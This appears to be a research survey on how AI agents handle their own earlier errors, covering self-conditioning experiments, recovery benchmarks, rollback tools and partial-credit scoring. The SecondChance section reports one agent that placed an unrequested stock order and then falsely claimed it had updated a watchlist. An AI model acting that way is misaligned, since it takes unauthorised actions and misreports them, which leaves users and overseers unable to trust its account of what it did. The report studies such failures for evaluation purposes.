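Marking against the key gives the two test-takers the largest possible difference in scores, although their arithmetic and writing may be equally good. Carrying the error forward reduces the difference to one mark, which is arguably too little if the test is meant to find people who can be trusted with a real decision. When the test supplies the table after step 1, the second test-taker never gets the chance to notice her mistake. Any difference in their scores then comes from steps 2 to 4, and she could easily score lower than the first.

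A designer can avoid some of this loss by delaying the rescue. If the test locks the answers and supplies the current table only at the end of step 3, the second test-taker has time to find her mistake and correct all three answers. The first still scores zero for those steps but gets a fair attempt at the recommendation. The drawback is that the first test-taker's arithmetic and comparison would again be marked wrong because of her mistake at step 1, unless the examiner also carried the error forward. PISA's scripts don't allow this delay, since teammates or events move the problem on after every scored decision.

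## Experiments on what models do with their own earlier errors

An evaluator can stop a language model partway through a task, rewrite the record of its earlier steps, and give it the same next step. If the model does worse after a history with mistakes than after a clean one of the same length, the mistakes caused the difference. Evaluators can also change the files the model works on, with or without changing the history.

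### A running total with planted mistakes

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs almost no planning or knowledge. The prompt lists 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. For the main tests, they used open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters from Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma3 families, and told the models to answer without writing out any reasoning.

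All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet by turn 15, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs, so its accuracy must have averaged below about 95.5% per turn.

Sinha and colleagues also scored each turn by whether the model added the right number to the total it had last reported. If the total should be 57 but the model has written 60, and the next word is worth −32, then 28 counts as correct. As in marking with error carried forward, a wrong total doesn't automatically lower the later scores. The scores still fell as the run went on.

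A model's accuracy could fall over a long conversation because of the length itself or because earlier mistakes make new ones more likely, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. To separate the two, they replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format and varied the share that were wrong. Even after an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduces accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, which shows that earlier errors also reduce it.

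Self-conditioning can't explain when the first error occurs, because until then the history contains no errors. It therefore matters only when a task allows repair or gives partial credit.

### Size, reasoning and a shorter history

Length affected larger models less. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 after a history with no errors, but they still lost accuracy as the share of errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because language models are trained to continue a text in the most likely way, and after many wrong answers, another wrong answer is more likely.

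Reasoning mode, in which models trained with reinforcement learning write out their thinking before they answer, removed the effect in the Qwen3 models. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may train the models to succeed at the task rather than produce a likely continuation, or deleting the thinking from earlier turns may help. Asking for step-by-step work did not remove the effect in Gemma3 models, which still lost accuracy with worked steps in their histories.

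Sinha and colleagues tested self-checking by telling models to verify their last total in every turn and, if necessary, add up the whole list again. Gemma3 models did better at first, but the checks filled their context windows, and their accuracy then collapsed sooner than it did without checking. The Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking.

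Shortening the history worked better. Gemma3 12B became more accurate when the software kept only the most recent turns, and the gain grew as it kept fewer. This suits a running total, which can be updated from just the last total and the next word. But in the speed-limit task, deleting the early steps could remove the only sign that the test-taker had opened the wrong table.

Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in failed runs that other researchers had annotated. They estimated that something similar occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA (research questions that require tools), 33% on WebShop (simulated online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). These figures come from logs, so the earlier and later errors could instead share a cause, such as a misunderstanding of the task from the start.

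### Keeping count

A running total combines several skills, so a wrong answer doesn't show which of them failed. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) scored the parts of a similar task separately. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning turned off, processed a ledger of 400 records. For each one, it had to write how many records it had processed so far, copy a code in capitals and add two numbers. If the code had appeared before, it had to flag a duplicate instead of giving the sum. The model's own answers stayed in its history.

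In 20 runs, the count was right on all 8,000 lines. The chance of a first error in copying the code or adding the numbers stayed fairly steady, at 0.4% to 0.5% per step. Only duplicate recognition clearly got worse, with the chance of a first error rising from 0.19% per step before step 200 to 1.1% after it.

Harder cases explain part of that rise. Duplicates of records from 150 or 300 steps earlier could appear only late in the run, and the model missed duplicates from 5 or 40 steps earlier no more often late in the run than early on. It also flagged new codes as old ones 39 times after step 200, compared with once before it. The error rate still rose when Serval counted only steps with no earlier mistake of any kind, so self-conditioning is probably not the whole explanation. But that analysis included only five late errors on each of the two computers that ran the experiment.

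Serval reports no conflict with Sinha and colleagues' finding that running totals quickly go wrong. Their task requires a lookup and an addition each turn, while the counter only goes up by one.

The counter did fail when Serval put a block of irrelevant text before every record, making at least one error in each of the 20 runs. The text had no detectable effect on copying or adding. On one computer, 5,072 of the 8,000 counts were wrong, although the chance of a first counting error was only about 0.7% per step. Roughly 95% of the correct counts came before the run's first error, so runs seldom recovered.

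Many of those wrong counts may have come from correctly adding one to a wrong number. Serval marks the counter against the true count, so one missed record makes every later line wrong until the model corrects the count. Under Sinha and colleagues' rule, a model that kept adding one would be marked correct on all the later lines. The two studies can therefore give very different accuracies for the same behaviour.

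Serval's first scoring program created another dependence between the results. It gave each line only one label, and a wrong count took priority over a wrong sum, so it labeled a line with both errors only as a counting error. After an outside review, Serval rescored every part separately.

Another experiment tested directly whether a wrong count carries forward. At about step 100, Serval changed the count in the model's last answer to ten more than the true number. Sixteen to twenty steps later, the count was still ten too high in all 20 runs. When a reminder of the true count came before each later record, all 20 runs returned to the true count within two steps. The instructions told the model to continue the count, so copying the error forward was not unreasonable.

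Serval then compared different kinds of help while the irrelevant text continued, using 20 runs of 200 steps for each.

| Added to the irrelevant text | Runs with a counting error | Wrong counts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 | 37% |
| Neutral text as long as the reminder | 19 | 43% |
| The true count once, after the first error | 15 | 21% |
| The true count before every record | 0 | 0% |

No run made a counting error when the true count was given before every record, which amounts to a rescue point at each step. A single reminder was less reliable. Of the 15 runs that received one, five never returned to the true count, and four returned but later lost it. Four stayed correct to the end, one was correct only briefly, and one ended too soon to judge. A correct value may therefore have little lasting effect if the wrong ones remain in the history. The experiment tested one small model without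 reasoning on a very simple counter, so other models may need fewer reminders.

### Clearing the workspace but keeping the conversation

Agents also store their work outside the conversation. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 68 data-analysis tasks averaging 33 questions each. The agents wrote Python code in a session that kept their tables and variables from one question to the next. Later questions often built on earlier results, changed a definition or returned to an older version of the analysis.

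The best of five models answered 48% of the questions correctly. Averaged over the models, accuracy was nearly 47 percentage points lower in the last tenth of a task than in the first, partly because later questions depend on more of the earlier work. But when an AI judge classified a sample of the errors, the most common long-horizon error was a correct step applied to a wrong earlier result.

To see whether a fresh start would help, Xu and colleagues cleared the code session once partway through each task, deleting all variables and intermediate results but keeping the conversation. They compared GPT-5.4's answers to the remaining questions with those from an uninterrupted run. The reset slightly improved results on tasks where the uninterrupted run got less than 70% of those questions right, and substantially worsened them on tasks where that run got more right.

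Xu and colleagues conclude that a reset removes corrupted work in a weak run and useful work in a strong one. The weak runs may also have improved by chance, because the study grouped tasks by their scores in the uninterrupted run and then used the same scores as the baseline. Some low scores were partly bad luck and would tend to rise in a second run even without a reset, while some high scores were partly good luck and would tend to fall.

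The study's other results allow a rough estimate of this effect. GPT-5.4's average score varied between three full runs with a standard deviation of 0.81 points. If luck affects each task independently, that implies a standard deviation of about 7 points for each task's score, while the tasks themselves differ by about 30 points. A task that scored 15% would then gain about 1 point on a second run, and one that scored 85% would lose about 2. The effect would be somewhat larger when a score covers only the questions after the reset. Luck could explain much of a slight gain, but probably not a substantial loss. A better test would group the tasks by their scores in one uninterrupted run, then compare the reset run with a second uninterrupted run.

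This reset doesn't supply a correct result, so it is not a rescue point. The agent has to rebuild its tables from a conversation that still includes its own wrong answers. If it misread a definition at the third question, it may well misread it again. In the speed-limit task, the equivalent would be clearing the test-taker's worksheet but leaving her note that the injury rate is 3.

### When the history and the workspace disagree

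In Sinha and colleagues' task, the running total exists only in the conversation, so correcting the history also corrects the work. But an agent's files or database can still hold an error after someone has removed it from the history. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tests the effects of the history and the workspace by changing each separately.

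The first experiment used AgentCE-Bench, where an agent fills a grid such as a weekly meal plan. It started from 319 saved states in which an agent had put a wrong value in the grid. Two other models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, continued from each state with four versions of the history but the same grid. The score was the share of the next few unfinished or wrong squares that had the correct value at the end.

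| History given to the model | Squares correct at the end |
|---|---|
| Original | 50% |
| Original plus a note with no useful information | 51% |
| Original plus a note that identifies the error and gives the correct value | 66% |
| Edited to show that the agent had entered the correct value | 44% |

The last two histories contain the same correct value, but one helps and the other does harm. If models only copied correct values from their history, both should help. The edited history also implies that the square needs no more work, so a model may never return to fix it. Pakhomov and colleagues consider this a possible explanation but can't confirm it, because the two histories also differ in who appears to have supplied the value and whether the mistake remains visible. Some of the difference may also come from running out of steps, since 71% of the continuations used all 24 permitted steps.

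Their second experiment used AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps with a shared database. They stopped an agent just after it had changed the database, for example by sending an email. They then varied whether the history showed the change as a success or a failure, and whether the database contained the change. The table gives the share of whole tasks that the same two models went on to complete.

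| Report in the history | Change missing from the database | Change present |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 28% | 49% |
| Failure | 45% | 38% |

The true report led to better results in both columns. The success report lowered results by 17 points when the change was missing and raised them by 11 when it was present. The same pattern was statistically clear in six of eight models.

These results limit what the self-conditioning finding implies for agents. Removing errors from the history can help a model that tends to repeat its mistakes, but the record of a mistake may be the only sign that something in the workspace needs repair. Software that summarises an agent's history to save space could do harm if it omits a failed action whose effects remain.

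### Starting from reference work or the model's own

Evaluators face a related choice in conversational question answering, where a question such as "When did she move there?" depends on earlier answers. They can fill the conversation with reference answers, called gold answers, or keep the model's own. Gold answers act as a rescue point before every question, so the test can't measure how a wrong answer affects the rest of the conversation. *Ditch the Gold Standard* (2021) challenged the use of gold answers in evaluation.

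Coding benchmarks involve the same choice about files. In the coding part of *EvoArena* (2026), agents update a program through a chain of changes, and each change starts from the reference code. The benchmark reports the share of changes an agent gets right and a chain score, which counts only the changes before its first failure. An agent that fails only the third of five changes scores 80% on the first measure and 40% on the second. The failed change doesn't affect the code for the fourth, so the chain score is lower only because the scoring rule excludes the later changes.

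*SlopCodeBench* (2026) makes agents extend their own code. At each stage, the agent receives a new specification and its existing files, but not the earlier conversation. A poor early decision can therefore make later features harder to add, an effect that would disappear if a reference solution replaced the agent's files. LongDS-Bench's reset instead keeps the conversation and deletes the work.

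In *SWE-Milestone*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 98 development goals from the histories of seven open-source projects, with each agent building on its own earlier code. Leading models score above 80% on isolated coding tasks, but the best of the 12 tested here scored only 38%. *Agentic Software* (2026) gives the same figures for a benchmark called EvoClaw, apparently an earlier name for this one. Agents kept adding features at a steady rate but failed to keep existing ones working, and faults built up faster than the agents fixed them.

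We can't attribute all of that drop to carried errors, because continuous work also differs from isolated tasks in other ways, such as session length. An agent's code can also be error-free but harder to extend than the reference code. A stricter comparison would give the same agent the same goal from both starting points, with the earlier conversation removed each time. The 98 goals also come from only seven projects, so they provide less evidence than 98 independent goals would.

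A lower average doesn't show whether the ranking of models changes when they start from their own code instead of reference states. On their own code, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest overall score and Gemini 3 Pro completed the largest share of goals in full, at 13%, but these are two measures from the same starting point, so they don't show a change either. The experiments on running totals give a reason to expect some changes in rank. A large model without reasoning can be almost perfect after a clean history and still lose accuracy after its own mistakes, so it could fall behind a reasoning model that scores slightly lower from reference states.

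### Planted errors and natural ones

An evaluator can plant the same error in easy and hard tasks to separate the effect of the error from the difficulty of the task. But a planted error may affect the model differently from one it would make itself.

Sinha and colleagues could give a model a history in which every answer was wrong, but a model that errs on 5% of turns would almost never produce such a history itself. Planted errors can also be less convincing to the model than its own. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly, corrupted one step of its written reasoning and had it continue from there. Sometimes the model openly corrected the error, sometimes it reached the right answer without mentioning the error, and sometimes the error led to a wrong answer. Because the model could already solve these questions, it may have noticed the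 error more easily than it would have on harder ones.

*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) trained models to spot and correct artificial mistakes inserted into reasoning. The training brought no significant improvement, even on simple tasks. Models handled their own mistakes worse than the artificial ones, and often repeated their own mistakes even after noticing them. An experiment with artificial mistakes may therefore overestimate how well a model would recover from its own in ordinary use.

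Of Pakhomov and colleagues' two experiments, only the one on AgentCE-Bench used real mistakes by agents. In 393 of 1,074 runs that the agent declared finished, the grid held a wrong value that the history had confirmed as successfully entered. In AppWorld, all 72 changes that the software reported as successful in the original runs had taken effect, so the researchers had to create a mismatch between report and result. The mistakes in AgentCE-Bench came from other models, so the experiment does not show whether a model would respond differently to its own.

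## Experiments on recovery from saved error states

Evaluators can avoid planting errors by letting agents make their own mistakes, saving the state right after each mistake, and starting several agents from each saved state. Agents started from the same state face the same error with the same files and history, and the evaluator can vary how much help each agent gets.

### Four levels of help

*SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) tested 12 language models this way. It started from 4,568 attempts by ten open models at tasks from τ²-bench, BFCL and AppWorld. A program replayed the attempts and flagged changes to the stored data that differed from the reference solution. A fixed procedure then chose 129 errors, balanced by type and by the size of the model that made them, without using the results of later recovery attempts.

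Errors like these often produce no warning. If an agent turns on roaming for the wrong phone line, the tool reports success because it did what the agent asked. Earlier tests of recovery mostly made a tool fail or withheld its confirmation, which gives the agent a sign that something is wrong.

Each model resumed from each saved state under four conditions. In the first, it received no help beyond the recorded history. The second added the notice "Note: an earlier action taken in this conversation was a mistake." In the third, the notice also identified the action. In the fourth, the model received a repair plan that described what the action had changed, gave a tested way to undo it if one existed, and explained when to involve the user. The two OpenAI models in the main study were not tested on AppWorld, which left 5,760 runs in total.

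Dokme and colleagues scored three outcomes separately. Correction means the damage from the selected error is gone at the end of the run. Task success means the run passes the benchmark's original tests. Complete recovery requires both, with no harm to other protected data. On τ²-bench, the agent must also meet the simulated customer's request, follow company policy, make no false claims and tell the customer about the error.

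### Errors that nobody could fix

A model that leaves an error in place may have had no way to remove it, so Dokme and colleagues looked for a fix to each error before testing any model. For 57 errors, they ran a sequence of permitted actions that removed the damage. For 15, the environment's code showed that no available action could remove it. Whether the other 57 could be fixed remained unknown.

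In one of the impossible cases, a user asked an agent to add a company's stock to a watchlist. The agent had no watchlist tool at that point, so it ordered a share and reported that it had updated the watchlist. The trading system can cancel an order but can't delete it, and the reference solution contains no order, so the agent can't restore the reference state. "Impossible" here means that the data can't exactly match the required state, though a real customer might be happy with a cancellation.

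As expected, no run corrected any of the 15 impossible errors. Runs corrected only four of the unknown ones, and 12 of the 57 errors with a known fix went uncorrected in every run. Even when a fix is known, the agent may not have had enough information to find it or been able to finish the whole task afterwards.

### What the help changed

GPT-6.1-sol, an OpenAI model, did best. The table shows its results beside the average for all 12 models, including errors that none of them could fix.

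| Help | All models: corrected | All models: complete recovery | GPT-6.1-sol: corrected | GPT-6.1-sol: complete recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9% | 1.5% | 21% | 16% |
| Notice | 2.3% | 1.9% | 21% | 15% |
| Location | 2.3% | 1.7% | 27% | 16% |
| Repair plan | 10.5% | 5.0% | 43% | 27% |

Without help, GPT-6.1-sol made 12 of the 22 complete recoveries, although it accounted for only 75 of the 1,437 runs. The average therefore gives little information about what the best models can do.

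A notice that there was an error hardly helped, and neither did telling the models where it was, so most models probably didn't know how to repair the damage or didn't try, even when they knew about the error. However, the plan set out a repair, while the notice included no instructions, so some of the plan's benefit may come simply from prompting the model to act. Testing a notice with an instruction to repair the damage would show how much.

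On τ²-bench, GPT-6.1-sol corrected 24% of errors without help, 29% with a notice, 37% with the error's location and 42% with a plan. The other 11 models corrected none without a plan.

Results on the 37 τ²-bench and BFCL errors with a known fix are a fairer measure of ability. With a plan, GPT-6.1-sol completely recovered from 54% of them, but six of the 12 models still recovered from fewer than 10%.

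### Success with the damage still there

In AppWorld, 84 runs passed the benchmark's tests, but 40 of them left the original error in place. In some of these, a duplicate payment remained. The tests evidently do not detect some kinds of damage.

A leftover error that might not affect another benchmark's scores can make a run fail in BFCL. BFCL checks the stored data against a reference after every turn, and no resumed run passed with the selected error uncorrected. An agent could therefore handle every later request properly and still fail because of one old mistake, like the first test-taker in the speed-limit task.

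Repeated runs on τ²-bench show how far the measures can diverge. Dokme and colleagues ran each model three times on each of the 18 errors with a known fix, for 54 runs per condition, and added another OpenAI model, GPT-5.5.

| Measure, out of 54 runs | No help | Notice | Location | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5: task success | 36 | 37 | 34 | 40 |
| GPT-5.5: error corrected | 0 | 0 | 1 | 29 |
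| GPT-6.1-sol: task success | 50 | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| GPT-6.1-sol: error corrected | 27 | 33 | 38 | 49 |
| GPT-6.1-sol: complete recovery | 20 | 27 | 32 | 44 |
| GPT-6.1-sol: complete recovery, if the agent must ask first | 9 | 7 | 2 | 43 |

With the help, GPT-6.1-sol's complete recoveries more than doubled, but its task success barely changed.

In the last row, a recovery counts only if the agent explained the error and got the customer's agreement before repairing it. Under this stricter rule, knowing the error's location seems to make GPT-6.1-sol worse, because it usually fixed the error at once and told the customer afterwards. When it was given the plan, which included an instruction to ask first, it lost only one recovery under the stricter rule. Whether knowing the location helps therefore depends on whether an agent should ask before repairing its own mistake, which is a policy decision.

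*ParaRecover* (Guan, Yin and Shen, 2026) found a similar gap in a test that combined real errors with injected ones. When errors had spread over several rounds of tool use, all the models finished between 89% and 94% of tasks, but their revised plans scored between 23 and 57 out of 100 for quality. The tools were simulated, and an agent could often finish after a poor revision by making extra calls, which is harder when the error has already changed a customer's account.

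### When the software makes the repair

Dokme and colleagues tested ten open models on 18 BFCL errors, which gives 180 runs per condition. In the condition closest to a rescue point, the testing software repaired the error, added the repair to the history and let the model continue. In another condition, the model received a plan with the exact corrective commands, including every argument, but had to run them itself.

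| Condition | Error corrected at the end | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 4 | 3 |
| Repair plan | 48 | 27 |
| Plan with the exact commands | 74 | 33 |
| Software makes the repair | 163 | 83 |
| Clean start, no error | – | 64 |

Each of the 180 runs paired a model with an error, and 177 failed without help. At least 80 of those 177 pairs succeeded once the software had repaired the state, so their original failures were poor evidence that the model lacked the skills for the remaining steps. But 97 runs failed even after the repair, so many models would have had trouble with the later requests anyway.

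Part of the jump from 3 to 83 comes from BFCL's scoring, because an uncorrected error fails the whole run. The experiment doesn't show how much the repair improved the later work and how much it only stopped the old error from failing the run. Marking each later request separately, with the error carried forward, would help distinguish the two effects.

Models often failed to apply a correction even when they had the exact commands, and 106 of those 180 runs ended with the error uncorrected. Among runs that ended with a correction in place, roughly half succeeded, whoever had made it (27 of 48, 33 of 74 and 83 of 163). Making the repair was therefore a large part of the difficulty, at least for these models.

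A supplied correction doesn't always last. In 20 of the 180 runs, the model undid the software's repair at least once, and 17 runs ended with the repair undone. An evaluator who uses rescue points should therefore check whether the supplied state lasts until the agent needs it.

The repaired runs succeeded more often than runs from a clean start, but this doesn't mean that an error followed by a rescue is better than no error. The 95% interval for the difference extends from about 25 points in favour of the repaired runs to 2 points in favour of the clean start. Runs from a clean start also include the earlier requests, which give the model more chances to fail. The clean-start results come from the original attempts, which probably include those where the 18 errors occurred.

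### Taking over later in a failed run

All these runs resume immediately after the error. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) also varied how much work the agent had built on the error. Six agents were given long desktop jobs using applications such as email, spreadsheets and online shops. In one failed run, an agent miscounted a list of ten award categories as nine and ordered nine trophies.

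The researchers knew the correct value at every stage of each job, so they could trace a failure to its decisive error. They repaired any unrelated earlier mistakes, leaving one error in the history. Each agent then took over its own failed runs, without a warning, at 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 steps after the error. This produced 2,250 cases from 619 failed runs.

The table gives the percentage of cases in which an agent completed the whole job in at least one of three attempts. The last column gives the same measure for agents starting from a clean state on the shorter tasks that Hu and colleagues used to build the jobs.

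| Agent | Cases | 0 steps | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | Short tasks, clean start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 69 | 20 | 24 | 21 | 20 | 26 | 19 | 85 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 139 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 0 | 69 |
| Kimi-K3 | 175 | 12 | 9 | 7 | 12 | 23 | 9 | 67 |
| EvoCUA-32B | 613 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 18 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 571 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| OpenCUA-72B | 683 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

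Success drops between 20 and 25 steps for all four agents that had any success at 20, though it doesn't fall steadily with depth overall. Hu and colleagues point out that agents could see only the 20 latest screenshots, so by step 25 they could no longer see the one that showed the error. GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 recognised that something was wrong more often at 25 steps than at 20 but finished fewer jobs, perhaps because later consequences revealed the problem after the evidence of its cause had gone.

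The data can't establish this explanation. GPT 5.5 has fewer than 12 cases per depth on average, so one case shifts its success rate by more than eight points, which is more than the gap between the highest and lowest rates in its row. The cases also change with depth, because Hu and colleagues could use a later takeover only if the run had lasted long enough and the error was not yet obvious. Of the 602 cases at depth 0, only 231 have a counterpart at depth 25, and those contain unusually well-hidden errors. Comparing only failures available at all six depths would keep the set of cases constant.

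The clean-start column exaggerates how much an inherited error lowers success, because it covers short tasks and a typical job combines three of them. If success on the three were independent, an agent that solved 85% of short tasks would complete at most about 61% of the jobs. The cases also come only from jobs that the agent had already failed, so they are probably harder for it than average. The experiment lacks a comparison with fresh attempts at the same failed jobs.

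Agents often recognised an error without fixing it. Claude Opus 4.8 recognised a problem in 44% of cases at depth 5 but completed none of them. Across the six agents, the average success rate was 15.6% for runs in which the agent recognised the error and 12.2% for runs in which it didn't. These averages may be unreliable. In the breakdown behind them, one agent has a 35% success rate for single runs, but no agent succeeded in more than 26% of cases even with three attempts. The success rate for single attempts can't be higher than the rate for the best of three, and Hu and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy.

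They also trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 8,577 examples in which an agent repaired a real failure and finished the job. Averaged over the six depths, the rate at which it recognized errors in its own failures rose from 20% to 35%, but its success rate rose only from 0.2% to 1.9%. On short tasks from a clean start, its success rate rose from 9% to 25%, while a control model trained on the same amount of successful, error-free work reached 14%. Wu and colleagues found no significant improvement from training on artificial mistakes, so the realism of the errors may matter, although the two studies differ in many other ways.

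### Letting the agent go back

In the experiments so far, an agent that found an error had to repair the current state. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) let agents return to an earlier saved state of their own run. The software restores both the files and the conversation, and adds the agent's note on what went wrong. This reset doesn't supply a correct result, but it can remove the damage if the agent picks a state from before the error.

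Zhuang and colleagues tested this on MettleBench, their set of 82 engineering tasks. Each task has a hidden, ordered list of 5 to 12 requirements. After each submission, the agent learns only the first requirement it has failed, and the run ends after five consecutive failures on the same one. They compared three strategies: going back to an earlier state, carrying on from the current state, and restarting the whole task with notes from earlier attempts. They also made this comparison on Terminal-Bench 2.0, using GPT-5.4.

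| After a rejected submission | MettleBench, GPT-5.4 | MettleBench, GPT-5.4 mini | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 62% | 34% | 79% |
| Restart with notes | 78% | 43% | 71% |
| Option to go back | 88% | 51% | 83% |

Restarting beat carrying on in MettleBench but did worse on Terminal-Bench. In the probability models discussed earlier, keeping progress always helped, because the agent saved its state only after a success. An agent that carries on from an error state keeps the damage as well as its progress. If it can go back to an earlier state, it can discard the damage without losing all of its progress.

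In one MettleBench task, an agent repaired a software library and then ran a program with the wrong setting, which overwrote six files it had to preserve. The agent could not recreate the originals when it carried on. Restarting restored the files but discarded the finished repair, and none of 26 restarts produced a complete solution. An agent that could go back returned to the moment before it ran the program, changed the setting and completed the task.

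The files, the conversation and the note all mattered. Restoring the conversation but not the files cut success with GPT-5.4 from 88% to 44%, well below the 62% for carrying on. This agrees with Pakhomov and colleagues' finding that a history that no longer matches the workspace can do harm. Restoring the files but keeping the full conversation gave 66%. Restoring both without the note gave only 51%, perhaps because the agent repeated its mistake.

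In the closest parallel to SecondChance, Zhuang and colleagues took 50 runs that had stopped after repeated failures and resumed each with and without the ability to go back. Agents finished 30% of the tasks when they could go back and 8% when they could only carry on. The sample favours going back because carrying on had already failed in these states, but these are also the states in which someone would want to go back.

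Each rejection in this study named an unmet requirement, so the results show what agents can do with feedback, not whether they notice errors without it. MettleBench also contains many ordinary operations that the usual tools can't reverse, which makes an undo function especially valuable there. The gain on Terminal-Bench was only four tasks out of 89. In real use, the software can restore only the files in the agent's workspace, so it could not unsend an email or cancel the order for nine trophies.

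### Whose errors, and which ones

In SecondChance, most models resumed from a history that another model had produced. The OpenAI models never resumed from their own mistakes, because only open models had made the original attempts. A model may be more likely to question another model's work than its own, or less able to interpret the reasons behind it. CUA-Recovery avoids this problem by returning agents to their own failures, but it removed unrelated earlier mistakes, so its histories contain fewer errors than those agents face in ordinary work.

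Neither sample shows how often agents recover from errors in general. Dokme and colleagues selected errors that had changed stored data, so their sample leaves out mistakes such as giving a customer wrong information. Hu and colleagues defined the decisive error as one the agent had not undone, which excludes every mistake it repaired in the original run. Without help, the open models in SecondChance recovered far less often on τ²-bench and BFCL than the small open model in Li and Cai's logs, which recovered from nearly a fifth of its erroneous steps. Those logs include errors that trigger a failure message or do no lasting damage, which are probably much easier to recover from.

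Automatic checks decided many of the labels and results. Of the 129 errors in SecondChance, 102 were checked by a program and an AI scan but not reviewed individually. In a check of 80 CUA-Recovery tasks, people passed 20, including all 15 that the AI judge passed. Success rates in that study may therefore be somewhat too low.

Many of the models are also far from the strongest available. The open models in SecondChance had between 4 and 235 billion parameters, and some ran with reasoning turned off or set low. GPT-6.1-sol also used low reasoning effort. In CUA-Recovery, GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 together supplied only 208 of the 2,250 cases, because they failed less often. When stronger agents do fail, it tends to be on the hardest tasks, so a low recovery rate may reflect task difficulty as much as a weakness in recovering.

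## Checkpoint and milestone scores compared with end-to-end success

When agents finish few tasks, the end-to-end success rate shows little about how close they came. Evaluators can credit unfinished work at scoring checkpoints, or start agents from prepared states and combine the success rates into a milestone estimate. Both methods produce a percentage that readers can easily mistake for the share of tasks an agent finishes on its own.

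Benchmarks that report partial and full scores for the same runs show how large that mistake can be. The best evidence on milestone estimates is a calibration study, which compares them with measured success rates. Such a study can only use tasks that agents complete often enough to measure, but evaluators mainly need milestone estimates for tasks where success is too rare to observe.

### Credit for an unfinished task

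Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *TheAgentCompany*, built a simulated software company with 175 office and programming tasks. Each task has checkpoints worth a set number of points. In one, the agent has to download the source code of a program called JanusGraph, build it and launch it as a server, and each stage is a checkpoint. The score for a run is

score = 0.5 × (points earned / points available) + 0.5 × F,

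where F is 1 if the agent passes every checkpoint and 0 otherwise. A run that earns 8 of 10 points scores 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Nine points give 0.45, and all ten give 1. Xu and colleagues wanted a strong reward for finishing, so an unfinished run always scores below 0.5.

Other scoring rules treat the same eight points very differently.

| Rule | Result for 8 points out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Share of points | 0.8 |
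| TheAgentCompany's formula | 0.4 |
| Full completion only | 0 |
| Pass mark of 60% | Pass |

*AgencyBench* (2026) uses the last rule. Its "pass rate" applies a cut-off to a partial score, so an agent could pass every task without a perfect score on any of them.

Partial credit doesn't remove the effect of errors carried over from earlier steps. An agent that can't download JanusGraph also loses the points for building and launching it, even if it is good at both.

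The best model in the study, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the tasks and scored 39.3% with partial credit. The gap is small partly because the formula halves the credit for unfinished tasks. The completion rate and score mean that the model earned about 26% of the points on the tasks it didn't finish and about 48% of the points overall.

### Two scores for the same runs

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from the XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong, tests agents on 108 computer tasks that take people a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expense claim by reading the rules, finding receipts in an email account, matching them to bank charges and responding to a new message that arrives while it is working. Tasks average about 27 checkpoints. The scoring software checks the computer's final state against all of them, so an agent doesn't lose points for taking an unexpected route.

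*RSIAgent* (2026) gives formulas for the benchmark's two scores. If sᵢ is the score on task i, from 0 to 1, and there are N tasks, then

partial score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N,

full completion = (number of tasks with sᵢ = 1) / N.

Full completion can't exceed the partial score, because every finished task adds 1 to both sums.

The last three rows of the table are results from the OSWorld 2.0 paper. The other rows are later results from *Computer Use*, a leaderboard kept by Snorkel AI, which helped with the benchmark. The last two columns are calculated from the first two. TheAgentCompany's formula is the average of the two scores.

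| Model and effort setting | Full completion | Partial score | Average score on unfinished tasks | TheAgentCompany's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, max | 44.3% | 77.7% | 60% | 61.0% |
| Muse Spark 1.3, max | 39.3% | 69.6% | 50% | 54.4% |
| Claude Opus 5, xhigh | 33.3% | 73.1% | 60% | 53.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 27.3% | 62.7% | 49% | 45.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, max | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% | 37.7% |
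| Claude Opus 4.7, max | 18.2% | 48.9% | 38% | 33.6% |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 13.0% | 49.5% | 42% | 31.3% |

The two scores differ by 30 to 40 points in every row. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports a similar gap for its own model, with 18.5% full completion and a 48.4% partial score.

No general formula can convert between checkpoint scores and end-to-end success rates. If Opus 4.8 passed each of 27 checkpoints independently with probability 0.548, it would complete a task about once in 11 million attempts, but it completed about one in five. Multiplying the probabilities underestimates success here because checkpoints in the same task tend to pass or fail together.

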